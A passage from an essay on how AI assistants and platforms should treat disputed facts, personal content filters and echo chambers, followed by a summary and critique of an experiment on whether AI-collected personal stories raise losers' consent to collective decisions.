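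This doesn't answer the whole objection, because if false claims about a disease stay visible, some readers will believe them and a few may die. The boundary is easier to defend for an assistant working for one person than for a platform that shows the same claim to millions, and a platform can reasonably choose not to recommend the claim. But a system that hides falsehoods on its own authority will also hide some truths, and its users will find it very hard to notice those mistakes.

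If assistants stopped giving verdicts whenever enough people objected, organised complaints could also put any fact off limits. From the 1950s tobacco companies spent heavily to make the link between smoking and cancer look doubtful, and a chatbot that presented both sides would have helped them. The boundary between fact and value therefore can't depend on how many people object, because people can contest a claim that is already settled. An assistant that receives ten thousand complaints has good reason to check the evidence again, but it should keep its answer if the evidence hasn't changed.

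Someone still has to judge which claims the evidence settles, and that person can be wrong, as some fact-checkers were about the origin of COVID-19. Companies can limit the damage by publishing the sources behind their answers on disputed claims and dating each change. A lobby that wanted a different answer would then have to point to new evidence, and everyone could see whether a company had given in to it without new evidence.

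An assistant can't be perfectly neutral, even when it declines to judge. An agent has to put emails in some order, and whatever comes first gets more attention. Setting out two positions can make a weak one look respectable. The assistant still has reason to withhold its opinion, because some defaults leave less room for hidden judgment than others. Sorting an inbox by time of arrival favours whoever wrote last, but its owner can see that and correct for it.

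An assistant that refuses to choose for people can also fail those who need help. A woman deciding whether to end a pregnancy may get little from a survey of moral philosophy. An assistant can help her without making the choice by asking what matters most to her, explaining her medical and legal options, and pointing out where her reasons conflict.

Finally, personal filters could isolate people. A man could hide every message that criticises his party and come to think that nobody criticises it. This risk is realistic, because most participants in the chatbot experiment picked the chatbot on their own side when they could choose. An agent can reduce the risk by showing him how many messages each filter hid and asking every few months whether he still wants that filter. A filter should also never change how the agent answers his questions. He can hide all news about vaccines, but if he asks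 whether vaccines cause autism, he should get the same answer as everyone else.

Some people will isolate themselves anyway. Preventing that would require someone else to decide what they should read, which is worse than the isolation.

### When the decision goes against you

A personal filter doesn't help someone who loses an argument about a rule that binds everyone, such as a social network's definition of harassment. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept a collective decision they opposed. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether hearing other people's experiences could increase this willingness.

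They recruited 181 American crowd-workers of mixed politics. The experiment went like this:

1. About half first spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives, their work and their views.
2. In a later session, everyone voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and strongly favouring domestic applicants over foreign ones.
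3. About half then saw a chart of people who had done the interview, arranged by how strongly an AI predicted they would support the proposal. They opened three profiles from across the range, where they could read about each person's experiences and hear recordings.
4. Everyone learned that the decision had gone against them. The researchers had staged this, and had picked the profiles on the chart to match the result.

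Seeing the chart had these effects, in standard deviations, on people who hadn't done the interview:

| Measure | Effect of the chart |
|---|---|
| Understanding of how the group reached the decision | +0.77 |
| Trust in the process | +0.71 |
| Willingness to go along with the decision | +0.34 (p = 0.06) |
| Support for the policy itself | +0.10 (not significant) |

People trusted the process much more without changing their minds about the policy, which is what losers' consent requires. The evidence that they would comply is weaker, because a result like that would occur about 6% of the time even if the chart had no effect.

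The chart raised trust much less among people who had done the interview, by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees felt more invested and so took losing harder. If so, the method works worst on the people a gatekeeper most needs to persuade, such as an author who has lost her account.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from hearing other people's experiences. Participants without the chart saw little more than the result and a brief justification. Those with the chart both saw where everyone supposedly stood and heard the recordings, so the experiment couldn't separate the effects of the two. In later interviews, participants who had not seen the chart asked for vote counts and reasons as well as other people's stories.

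These group decisions were about values, and the method helps little with questions of fact. Hearing from the flour supplier's other customers wouldn't show whose bank account is on the invoice. A platform also couldn't play recordings to everyone whose post it removes, but it could use them when it writes its rules. People who want stricter rules on harassment could hear from someone who lost an account over a joke, and people who want looser ones could hear from someone whom strangers threatened for months. Participants would probably accept AI helping in this way, because they were comfortable with it collecting and summarising views, though they didn't want it to make the final decision.

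Anyone who plans to use this method should worry that people came to trust a process whose result the researchers had fixed in advance, partly because they had seen profiles chosen to fit that result. A company could do the same with real decisions by picking moving stories that supported a rule it had already written. Users would see the process as more legitimate but have no more say in it. Some participants suspected, with reason, that the percentages were fake. To use recordings honestly, a platform would have to let someone independent choose them before it knew which rule would win.
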